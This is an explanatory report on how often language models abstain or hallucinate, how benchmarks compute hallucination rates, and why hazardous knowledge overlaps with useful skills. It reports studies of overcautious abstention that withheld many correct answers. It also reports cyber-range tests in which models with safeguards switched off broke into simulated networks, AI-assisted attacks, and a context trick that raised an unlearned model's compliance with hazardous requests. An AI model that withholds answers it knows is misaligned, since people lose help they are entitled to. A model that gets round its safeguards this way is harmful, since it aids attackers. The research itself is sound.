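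GPT-4o lost more than half of its correct answers when it was allowed to abstain in an experiment at Google DeepMind. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model first got 63.7% of 1,000 SimpleQA questions right, choosing from four possible answers each time. The researchers then added an option to abstain and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did. GPT-4o got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on the other 56.6%. Roughly 60% of the answers it withheld would have been right. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose only to 69.1%, so a model can abstain often and still be little better than random at choosing which questions to skip. The warning probably made GPT-4o too cautious, and guesses are more likely to succeed on multiple-choice questions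 than on open-ended ones.

The number of right answers lost depends on how well a system identifies its likely errors. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared training a model to abstain with leaving the model unchanged and adding a filter that withholds any answer whose confidence score is too low. For a fair comparison, they set the filter to answer the same share of questions as the trained model. Otherwise, a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right might look better than one that answers 80% and gets 90% right, even though the second might do just as well on its 5% most confident answers.

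When a filter used a simple confidence score, based on the probabilities the model gave to its own words, about 40% of the withheld answers were right. The share fell to about 15% with a better score, based on how much the meanings of several sampled answers differed. The model trained to abstain was no better at choosing what to withhold, but it made fewer errors overall because training had also taught it more right answers. It was hard to adjust, since retraining it with different rewards for abstaining barely changed how often it answered. A filter is easier to adjust because a developer can set its threshold low for a quiz and high for medical advice.

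A filter that works well on one set of questions may work poorly on another. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a separate component to predict whether each answer from the model Qwen3-14B was right. On new questions from the quiz collection used in training, the system answered 30.9% of questions, up from 20.2% with the original filter, and the error rate on those answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second collection, it scored higher than the original filter but lower than a system that always abstains.

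### How a model comes to answer or abstain

Models seem to decide whether to abstain by comparing something like internal confidence with a threshold, so better training may not be the only way to improve those decisions. Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o's confidence in its original answer predicted later abstention much better than question difficulty did. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 77% confidence. The change around that threshold was gradual, so it sometimes answered below it and abstained above it.

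To test whether confidence causes the choice to abstain, the researchers used Gemma 3 27B, a model whose internal activity they could change. They recorded its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, on 25 questions where it was confident and 25 where it was not. They then added or subtracted the average difference between the two sets as the model worked through 500 other questions. The strongest push towards low confidence made it abstain on 66.5% of them, and the strongest push towards high confidence on only 7.0%. The accuracy of the answers it gave changed much less, from 59.2% to 53.7%. The researchers could therefore control how often Gemma abstained, but they did not make it much better at choosing which questions to answer.

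Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that produce this choice. They studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion weights, on questions that had an answer and questions that did not, such as a question about a passage that lacks the relevant fact. From the model's scores for the first token of its reply, the researchers took the highest among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest among tokens that begin an abstention:

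margin = best answering score − best abstaining score

If the margin is above zero, the model leans towards answering. The margin's sign matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models held some information about which questions they couldn't answer, but it was still zero or above for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

The researchers then attached an adjustable gate to each component of the network and trained the gates to separate the two kinds of question. In one run, the training also pushed every gate to open, and in another it pushed every gate to close. The components whose gates resisted this push mattered to the choice between answering and abstaining. They made up about 5% of the network in a typical model. Components that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, and those that favour abstaining act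 later, often too weakly to overcome the lean towards answering.

Moderately strengthening the abstaining components reduced the rate of answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised the rate of abstentions on answerable ones from 32.0% to 41.5%. By contrast, a small classifier that used the activity of all these components cut wrongful abstentions to 12.7% and raised the share of correct choices between answering and abstaining by 12.2 points, to 81.4%. The models therefore withheld many answers because they made poor use of information they already had, and a better method could reduce this loss. However, the study did not test wrong answers to answerable questions, such as a question about a birthday that is on record but that the model never learned.

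The wording of a conversation can also change how often a model abstains. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a confident earlier statement by the assistant lowered a Gemma model's abstention rate by 31.9 points when the evidence was neutral. A user who insisted on a claim raised the abstention rate of another model, gpt-oss, by 41.3 points. The user asked the model to confirm something, so part of that rise may have come from the model replying that it could not.

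### What users lose

A bare "I don't know" is often less helpful than it could be. Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what PGGB stands for, and got three different wrong answers. A human assistant might have asked where the user had seen the letters. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a small model similarly trained to explain, when it abstains, what is missing from the question or why the question has no answer. It matched or outperformed much larger models at this, so a useful abstention may not require a more capable model.

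The evidence on whether people dislike abstentions is weak. WildBench, the one benchmark that gives some credit for uncertainty, uses AI graders to score replies to real users' requests out of 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a partly false answer, but this reflects the judgement of the people who wrote the instructions. None of the experiments above tested which users preferred, or whether they would stop using a model that abstained on nearly half of their questions, as GPT-5 did with the check. SimpleQA is a deliberately hard test, so the same check would probably withhold fewer answers in everyday use.

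### Does less hallucination mean less invention?

In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) found that methods for reducing hallucination had no general effect on creativity. They had expected creativity to fall, because creative work needs ideas that the training data doesn't contain. They tested three methods on models with between 1 and 70 billion weights. In chain of verification, a model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them and revises the draft. DoLa subtracts the predictions of an earlier layer from those of a later one, to favour words that emerge as the model processes the text. Retrieval supplies the model with relevant documents.

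The models solved programming problems and wrote stories under increasingly strict constraints. For the programs, the researchers measured originality as the share of techniques that did not appear in about 30 human solutions to the same problem. For the stories, they measured the variety of word sequences. Chain of verification increased originality for most models, typically by 2% to 8% and by 12.5% at most. DoLa reduced it slightly, usually by less than 3% and by about 8% at most. Retrieval, which the researchers tried only on programming, had no consistent effect. None of the methods had much effect on how well the models met the constraints.

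These results are evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and invention, but they have little bearing on abstention, because none of the three methods makes a model decline to answer. The measures are also crude, since a new technique counts as original even if the program fails, and a story with varied wording may have an unoriginal plot.

A model that declines to guess at facts can still invent details when it recognises a request as fiction, since a made-up birthday for a character in a novel deceives nobody. But a chemist may want to hear a hypothesis that has only a 10% chance of being right, and a model that needs 90% confidence before it answers would withhold it. The model could instead present the hypothesis as a guess, and then the chemist would lose nothing. Kalai and colleagues note that their scoring into right, wrong and abstain leaves out hedged answers of this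 kind.

### A smaller flaw, but not a free repair

In these experiments, abstaining replaced some or most of a model's false answers with missing ones. This is usually an improvement, because a reader who sees "I don't know" can look elsewhere. In the four-model experiment, the check prevented between two and four errors for every right answer it withheld. But abstaining isn't always worthwhile. In the multiple-choice test, GPT-4o gave up about three right answers for every two errors it avoided, which makes sense only if an error does at least one and a half times as much harm as a right answer does good.

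The theory of pretraining doesn't require a model to lose correct answers when it declines to guess. A system that could perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones would withhold only the wrong ones and lose no accuracy. Real systems separate them imperfectly, and the loss is greatest where a model has partly learned a subject. Better confidence scores have already reduced it. Hallucination is therefore inseparable from a model's useful answers only to the extent that current methods can't tell the two apart, and the loss could shrink further if those methods improve.

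## How often do reasoning models and retrieval tools still hallucinate?

Published hallucination rates for recent language models range from 1% to 97%. These rates come from tests that differ in their models, questions and denominators. Testers can divide the number of false answers by the number of all questions, of questions the model tried to answer, or of questions it did not answer correctly. The same replies give a different rate with each denominator, so a rate quoted without one is a poor guide to how often a model tells users something false.

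### What the rate is a share of

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, divides by the questions a model failed to get right. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its benchmark of 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. They meant the questions to be so hard that only an expert in the field would know the answers. The models answer from memory, without a search tool, and a prompt tells them to abstain unless they are confident. Another model then grades each reply as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted, and

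hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (partly right + wrong + not attempted)

In November 2025, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, meaning it gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining questions, or about 49% of all the questions.

This rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and declines the other 30. Its rate is 30/60, or 50%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, its rate rises to 30/40, or 75%, although it still gets 30 wrong. A model that knows very little can also have a low rate. In summer 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion weights. A model that small can't know many of the answers, so it must have declined nearly all the questions.

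Artificial Analysis therefore ranks models by a net score, the percentage of questions they get right minus the percentage they get wrong. This is the scoring rule from the previous section, with a penalty of 1 for each error.

### A year of change on one benchmark

A model's accuracy and net score together show how many of its answers were wrong. The table gives this breakdown for GPT-5 and for several models that led on accuracy or net score. Some figures are calculated from rounded scores, so they could be off by about a point, or by a few points for the two Fable models' hallucination rates.

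| Model | Period | Right | Wrong | Withheld or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Summer 2026 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Late 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | Late 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

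When the benchmark came out, only three of the models tested gave more right answers than wrong ones, and Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score of 4.8. A year later, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Gemini 4 Carbon a net score of 54. Gemini 4 Carbon gave almost thirteen right answers for each wrong one, and Claude Fable 5.1 gave about three. The late 2026 figures come from a revised set of questions, from which Artificial Analysis had removed those that models now answer easily. This lowered most models' scores, so the table probably understates the improvement.

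Voss (2026) reports a lower rate for Gemini 4 Carbon in a press article, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*. The article doesn't give the reasoning setting, but it seems to be lower than the one used for the 11% in the table. Both rates are percentages of the questions the model didn't answer correctly. Voss also reports that the model answered at least 45% of all questions correctly, so it gave wrong answers to at most about 2.3% of all questions.

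Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon improved in different ways. Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but it guesses wrong on about two thirds of the rest instead of declining to answer. Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 9 percentage points fewer right and 17 points fewer wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 is therefore the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

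Hallucination rates have not fallen steadily from one model to the next. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than its predecessor on AA-Omniscience, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when uncertain. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) similarly found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly more accurate than GPT-5.5 but hallucinated more. Models with similar accuracy can also make very different numbers of errors, which suggests that hallucination is not a fixed consequence of knowledge. Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5 differ by only 6 points in accuracy, but Claude Fable 5 made more than four times as many errors, even though its questions were easier.

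None of these percentages describes everyday use, because the questions are deliberately obscure and people can often let the model search for obscure facts.

### Invented packages, court cases and concepts

Some hallucinations are names of things that don't exist, which makes them easier to count. Programmers build software from packages, ready-made code that they download by name from public registries. If a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, an attacker can register the name and publish malicious code under it.

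In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five models about 40,000 programming prompts each in April 2026 and later checked the packages they named against the live Python and JavaScript registries. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions were invented. Spracklen and colleagues, who compiled the prompts, had found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones in 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the new test, had caught up with the commercial models at 4.8%, but the best commercial rate had not improved, at 3.63% compared with 3.59% in 2024. Churilov ran the Claude models without extended reasoning and GPT-5.4-mini with very little, so the results don't show what reasoning would change.

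The ranking again depends on the denominator. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package mention, at 5.0%, but the lowest share of replies with an invented package, at 2.2%. It declined or returned no usable code for nearly a third of the prompts, and those replies mention no packages. The rates also depend on how packages are checked. Churilov first used a fixed list of package names from 2025, so he wrongly counted some newer packages as inventions, along with some real packages that go by a different name in code. Correcting these mistakes lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

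All five models invented the same 104 package names. Random guesses would rarely coincide like this, so the models have probably learned similar patterns in how programmers name packages. An attacker who registers one of these names could reach users of several companies' models. People registered only about 1% of the invented names within six months. However, at least 23 names the models suggested had belonged to malicious packages that the registries had removed.

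According to Voss, a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases with AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one of them, two attorneys had to pay more than $110,000 after they submitted briefs with 15 nonexistent cases and eight made-up quotations. The tracker's count can't show how often models invent citations, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. The count could grow eightfold because more lawyers use the tools, or because judges and opponents have learned to check, even if the models invent cases less often than before.

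In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested whether models notice when something doesn't exist. They recombined parts of real terms and names to make 62,411 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of text with more than 2 trillion tokens. They asked models about the rest and counted every reply other than an abstention as a hallucination. Six fairly small open models, with 7 to 12 billion weights, hallucinated on 16.2% of the questions about whether the thing existed and 33.4% of the questions about what it meant. A question about meaning implies that the thing exists, and the models often accepted this.

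Among the six models, Gemma 3 hallucinated in 73.3% of its replies and Llama 3.1 in 7.3%. But the models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones, so some of their apparent reliability was general caution. The scoring is also strict. Jung and Gonen would count it as a hallucination if a model explained "levamisole dermatitis", one of the invented terms, as a skin inflammation caused by the drug levamisole, even though that is a sensible reading of the words.

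Models may be more likely to hallucinate about obscure things than about entirely invented ones. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models 350 short questions, some about fabricated artworks and research papers and others about real but little-known ones. The models tended to abstain on the fabricated items and guess about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure painting leaves enough traces in the training data to make a guess seem worthwhile, while a fabricated one leaves none. Their models may have handled fabricated items better than the six above because some, such as GPT-5.2, were newer and stronger. Jung and Gonen also built their names from real parts, which would have left traces in the training data even though the full names had not.

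### Does reasoning raise or lower the rate?

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which gives it a chance to catch a mistake. Those steps could also lead it to accept a guess. In the main test in HalluHard, Fan and colleagues ran some models at several levels of reasoning effort, so the results can be compared across levels.

The test has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Outside programming, the tested model must cite a source for every factual claim. An automated judge picks up to five claims from each reply, looks up the cited sources, reads their full text where possible, and checks whether each source exists and supports the claim. The hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail either check.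 A true statement with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination, so these rates are higher than the rates of false statements alone. On a sample of about 120 claims, the judge agreed with human annotators 88% of the time on whether a source supported a claim, so small differences between models mean little.

On the legal questions, without web search, the two models responded differently to more effort:

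| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | not tested |
| Low | 28.8% | 46.2% |
| Medium | 33.5% | 44.7% |
| High | 25.7% | 44.8% |

Some reasoning helped GPT-5.2 a great deal, but the benefit didn't grow steadily with effort. Claude Opus 4.5 barely changed, and across all four subjects the reasoning and ordinary versions of DeepSeek's model were also nearly equal, at 76.8% and 75.8%. More effort also made the replies longer. Claude Opus 4.5 made 1,184 checkable claims at low effort and 1,454 at high effort. Its failure rate stayed almost the same, so the number of failed claims rose from about 550 to about 650.

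Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) found in *HalluWorld* that reasoning made two models slightly worse overall. To avoid having to judge open-ended answers, they used small simulated worlds where a program can always determine the truth. In the largest test, a model reads a description of a grid with objects, doors and hazards such as fire, and answers 839 questions about it. Some questions are about what is in view, what was in view earlier, or what would happen after a given action. Others can't be answered from the description, and the model should say so.

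With reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.6's error rate rose from 5.9% to 6.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 7.2% to 7.7%. The overall changes were small because both models made fewer errors about what was in view but more about the effects of actions. For Claude Opus 4.6, the first rate fell from 3.7% to 1.7% and the second rose from 20.1% to 25.2%. The rise is surprising, because working out the effects of an action seems like a task for step-by-step reasoning. Some of these levels contain notice-boards with false information, and Liu and colleagues found that models tended to trust such signs over what they had observed. The scores don't show whether reasoning made this worse.

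It is also debatable whether a wrong prediction about a fire is a hallucination. Liu and colleagues count any statement that contradicts the simulated world, while Fan and colleagues exclude faulty reasoning, such as arithmetic mistakes. Part of the disagreement about reasoning is therefore about which errors count as hallucinations.

Comparing different models can overstate how much reasoning reduces errors. In the grid test, the reasoning models o3 and GPT-5.5 had error rates of 6.8% and 5.0%, compared with 12.6% for the non-reasoning GPT-4o. But Claude Opus 4.6 without reasoning did better than o3, so much of the gap must come from other differences between the models.

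Reasoning doesn't reliably make models abstain either. On the short questions about artworks and papers, GPT-5.2 abstained much more often with reasoning than without, especially on obscure items, while DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less with it. Jung and Gonen found that reasoning models were often no better than smaller general-purpose models at declining to answer questions about invented concepts.

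These results make sense if reasoning helps only when the model already has something to reason from. DeepSeek's R1 could count the letters in a word by spelling it out because the question contained all the information it needed. But reasoning can't supply a birthday that was missing from the training data. At best, it can lead the model to notice that it doesn't know, and developers seem to differ in how well they have trained their models to do this.

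### Errors that survive retrieval

A retrieval-augmented tool fetches documents and has the model answer from them, so it can supply facts the model never learned. This works very well on short factual questions. In the four-model experiment described earlier, GPT-5 answered about half of the SimpleQA questions correctly from memory. Fan and colleagues cite a SimpleQA score of 95.1% for the same model with reasoning and web search. An estimated 3% of the benchmark's questions are faulty.

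Hallucinations are still common in longer answers to harder questions, even with web search. In the main HalluHard test, web search reduced the average hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning. But GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions rose from 33.5% to 35.6%, and Claude Opus 4.5's rate on programming questions rose from 25.7% to 29.0%.

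Some errors occur because a tool retrieves the wrong document. A legal tool might fetch a ruling that a higher court later overturned, and then summarise it accurately. Fan and colleagues treat this as a retrieval failure rather than a hallucination because the summary matches its source, but the user still gets a wrong answer.

In other cases the tool has the right document and the model misreads it. Summarization tests isolate this problem because the tester supplies the document. The software company Vectara ranks models by how often their summaries contain statements that the document doesn't support. It had to replace its original test with a harder one after the best models' scores bunched together at the top. Voss reports July 2026 rates of 7% for GPT-5.4 and 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The layout of the evidence can also affect the error rate. In HalluWorld, GPT-4o made errors on 6.8%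 of questions when Liu and colleagues described the grid as a list of objects, but on 13.6% when they drew it in text characters.

A model can also cite a real and relevant source for a claim the source doesn't support. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, a model cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that the benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge", but the benchmark requires answers that don't change over time. Checking only that the paper exists would not catch this error.

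This kind of error remained common after search had removed most invented references. Using questions about research papers, Fan and colleagues measured how often the reference was wrong and how often the source did not support the claim, and found that some claims had both problems.

| Model | Wrong reference | Claim not supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| The same, with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
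| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| The same, with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

With search, at least 45% of GPT-5.2's claims cited a correct reference that didn't support them. This is partly because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results, so they may have filled in details from an abstract or from memory. GPT-5.2 retrieved more research papers, while Claude Opus 4.5 relied more on encyclopedias. Fan and colleagues think this difference explains why Claude's claims were better supported.

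In long conversations, models can also make errors by relying on their own earlier replies as evidence. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first turn reappeared in later turns. In programming, however, the hallucination rate fell from turn to turn because the follow-up questions became narrower and left less room for fabrication.

Commercial retrieval tools also hallucinate. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) reported hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for legal research tools that answer from databases of law. Fan and colleagues took most of their legal questions from that study, and with web search their two models failed on 33.0% and 35.6% of claims. The two studies' rates aren't directly comparable, because Fan and colleagues tested general-purpose models on the open web and scored single claims, while the earlier study scored whole answers.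 But the later results show that newer models with a search tool still make many unsupported claims about the law.

### Missing knowledge or unused evidence?

The errors on AA-Omniscience start with missing knowledge, since the models have no documents to consult. Most invented packages and court cases start the same way, and a search can often prevent them. The drop in wrong references from 28.1% to 6.4% suggests how much a search can help. A lookup can still fail, because an invented package name passes the check once an attacker has registered it.

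Errors in summaries and in HalluWorld's questions about visible objects come from poor use of evidence, because the model has everything it needs. The unsupported claims in HalluHard are harder to classify, because the published rates combine two kinds of error. The model may have misreported a full paper, which better reading would have prevented, or it may have seen only an abstract, in which case it lacked the evidence and should have claimed only what the abstract supports.

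The minimum error rate for pretrained models concerns facts that the training data doesn't contain, so it doesn't imply either kind of poor use. The best models now make few errors when they only have to report what they are shown. In the grid test, GPT-5.5 misreported 0.4% of what was in view, but it still got a quarter of the questions about the effects of actions wrong.

Fan and colleagues expect unsupported citations to become less common as models spend more computation on finding and reading their sources. They consider obscure facts inherently hard because new ones keep appearing. That is a good reason to expect models always to have gaps in their knowledge, but a weaker reason to expect them always to fill those gaps with falsehoods. For example, Gemini 4 Carbon failed to give a fully correct answer to about 41% of the questions on AA-Omniscience but answered only about 5% of them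 wrongly.

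## Why does useful knowledge double as hazardous knowledge?

Hazardous knowledge is harder to deal with than hallucination because it is true and honest users want it too. How much of it a developer could remove without making the model much less useful depends largely on how general the knowledge is.

### From single facts to general skills

The most specific dual-use knowledge is facts about a particular weapon, such as which changes would make a given pathogen more lethal. Laboratory and programming techniques are more general, because both weapon-makers and ordinary researchers use them. Skills such as planning and debugging are more general still and help with almost any task.

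| Level | In biology | In computer security | Who else needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon-specific facts | How to make a given pathogen more dangerous | A working attack on one unrepaired flaw | A few specialists |
| Shared techniques | Growing cells, joining pieces of DNA | Searching code for mistakes, probing a network | Many researchers and engineers |
| General skills | Planning experiments, working out why one failed | Planning, programming, debugging | Nearly everyone |

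A developer could in principle remove weapon-specific facts without making a model much less useful, because few people have a good reason to ask for them. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that leaving a capability out of the training data works only if the developer finds almost every text that gives rise to it. A developer could conceivably do this for facts about one pathogen, but doing it for debugging would mean throwing away most of what people have written about software, along with much other writing in which someone works out what went wrong. The resulting model would be less dangerous, but it could no longer do most of what people use it for.

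Useful and hazardous knowledge also overlap inside the model. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, gives three reasons. Harmless and hazardous tasks use the same technical vocabulary, so a model represents them similarly from the start. Its early and middle layers build general concepts, and the representations of the two kinds of task diverge mainly in later layers. Networks also store more features than they have dimensions, so the same units represent unrelated concepts. For example, the theory behind a civilian power reactor is also part of the theory behind a nuclear weapon, and a model gains little by learning it twice.

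### Finding a flaw to repair it or to exploit it

Computer security is the clearest case of dual use because so much of the hazard comes from general skills. Maintainers and intruders both start by reading code or probing a network, guessing where it might be weak, and testing the guess. Their work differs only after they confirm a flaw. Carlini and colleagues traced their model's skill at attacks to general improvements in coding and reasoning. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, sees the same pattern across the industry.

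AISI measures this skill on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then spent five months building a much harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

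AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models broke into the new network in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
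| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The result therefore doesn't show what a member of the public could do with the released versions, or how either model would fare against an alert security team. But AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments, and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. A good engineer does the same when a system breaks, so it is hard to see how a developer could train this ability out of a model without making it worse at engineering.

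The evidence of defensive use comes from slightly earlier models. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how teams from nine government organisations spent a month using leading models to search their public code for flaws. It cites Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, which had both completed AISI's easier range, as examples of the recent jump in ability, but it doesn't specify which models each team used. The teams spent £13,000 on model usage and recorded 407 findings, at about £32 each. They repaired all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the flaws.

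One of those flaws let an outsider run code on a government system by posting a specially written comment. To judge how serious it was, the team had to work out what an intruder could do next, such as stealing the system's access credentials. Anyone else who produced that analysis first would have had a plan of attack. Similarly, when AISI tested its own computing environment, a model found, for under £150, a series of steps that would let an ordinary user reach other users' data. AISI closed the gap.

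Attackers and defenders begin with the same work but may not benefit equally. A defender has to check each finding, decide which ones matter, and write and install a repair, while an intruder needs only one flaw that works. The government teams found that models produced possible flaws far faster than people could check them. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has also warned that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

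Events in autumn 2026 fit both the hope that AI would help defenders and the fear that it would help attackers. In early November, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), developers of the kernel at the core of the widely used Linux operating system had repaired more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month, and experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks. The attackers were using software designed for red teaming, in which security staff attack their own organisation to test its defences (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new; AI had made familiar attacks faster and cheaper.

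### Biology and the work that text can't do

A model can carry out a cyberattack itself, but in biology someone usually has to turn its advice into laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much that advice helps beginners. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, they attempted tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was one that researchers use to carry genes into cells. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols or teacher.

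The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the ordinary web, including search engines and YouTube, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block hazardous requests. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%).

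The models did help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance, though it was significant among participants who attended nearly all the sessions. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

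That range is wide because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence against a very large effect of these models on beginners, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

The participants' difficulties also suggest why the models helped so little. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows hand movements and what healthy cells look like better than text does. In the DNA task, where a small mistake ruins the result, the models often supplied wrong sequences and reagents. The AI group ordered its first materials sooner but was no more likely to order the right ones. Beginners may not know enough to notice such mistakes, so an expert might have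 gained more from the same models.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, and models have improved much since. Developers now publish their own judgements in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In its card for Claude Opus 5, released in 2026, Anthropic treats the model as having "CB-1" capabilities. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's assessments, explains that such a model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic does not treat the model as having reached the higher level, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. It thinks the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons, though it is uncertain about this.

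These judgements don't contradict the trial, because a trial can find no significant average benefit without ruling out a serious effect. A developer may therefore treat a model as capable partly out of caution. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, whose series was among those in the trial, it added protections as a precaution because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic science background.

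The knowledge involved in CB-2 is more general than in CB-1. Descriptions of known weapons already exist, but nobody has written instructions for a novel one, so a model would need the skills of a good researcher. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the specialised expertise needed to design such a weapon. According to an outside assessment, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, the newest automated test for this threshold that MCNAIR knew of dated from May 2026. If the tests change more slowly than the models, developers will find it harder to tell when general research skill has become hazardous.

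### Harmless pieces and outside documents

Suppose a developer deletes every text that states how much weight a certain bridge can bear, but keeps texts that give its dimensions and materials, along with some engineering textbooks. A strong model can still calculate the limit from what is left, though a weak one cannot. Siddiqui and colleagues argue that hazardous knowledge may return in the same way, because a model can combine harmless facts and reasoning steps that its developer left intact. They conclude that nobody can guarantee that a removed capability will not return.

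They present the recombination of harmless pieces as an open problem and don't measure how often it happens. It should become more common as models improve, since it depends on general reasoning. According to *CB Threat Models*, Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview found that the model has a significant ability to combine knowledge from different fields. Scientists want that ability for interdisciplinary research, and recombining harmless pieces would require it too.

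But a model can't recover every deleted fact by reasoning. Some facts about weapons can probably be learned only by experiment, and an attacker who trusted the model's guess about them would waste time and materials. Deletion should therefore protect best against misuse that depends on such facts, and worst where a model can derive the answer from textbook principles.

Documents weaken even that protection. A developer controls what a model learned in training, but a user can paste in a paper or let the model search for one, and the model can then work with facts that its weights don't contain, including facts the developer deliberately left out. Even a harmless text in the prompt may make a model more likely to comply with hazardous requests. In one of Ronchetti's tests, a small model that had undergone unlearning complied with 1.5% of hazardous requests, but with 15.8% when a legitimate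 scientific example came first.

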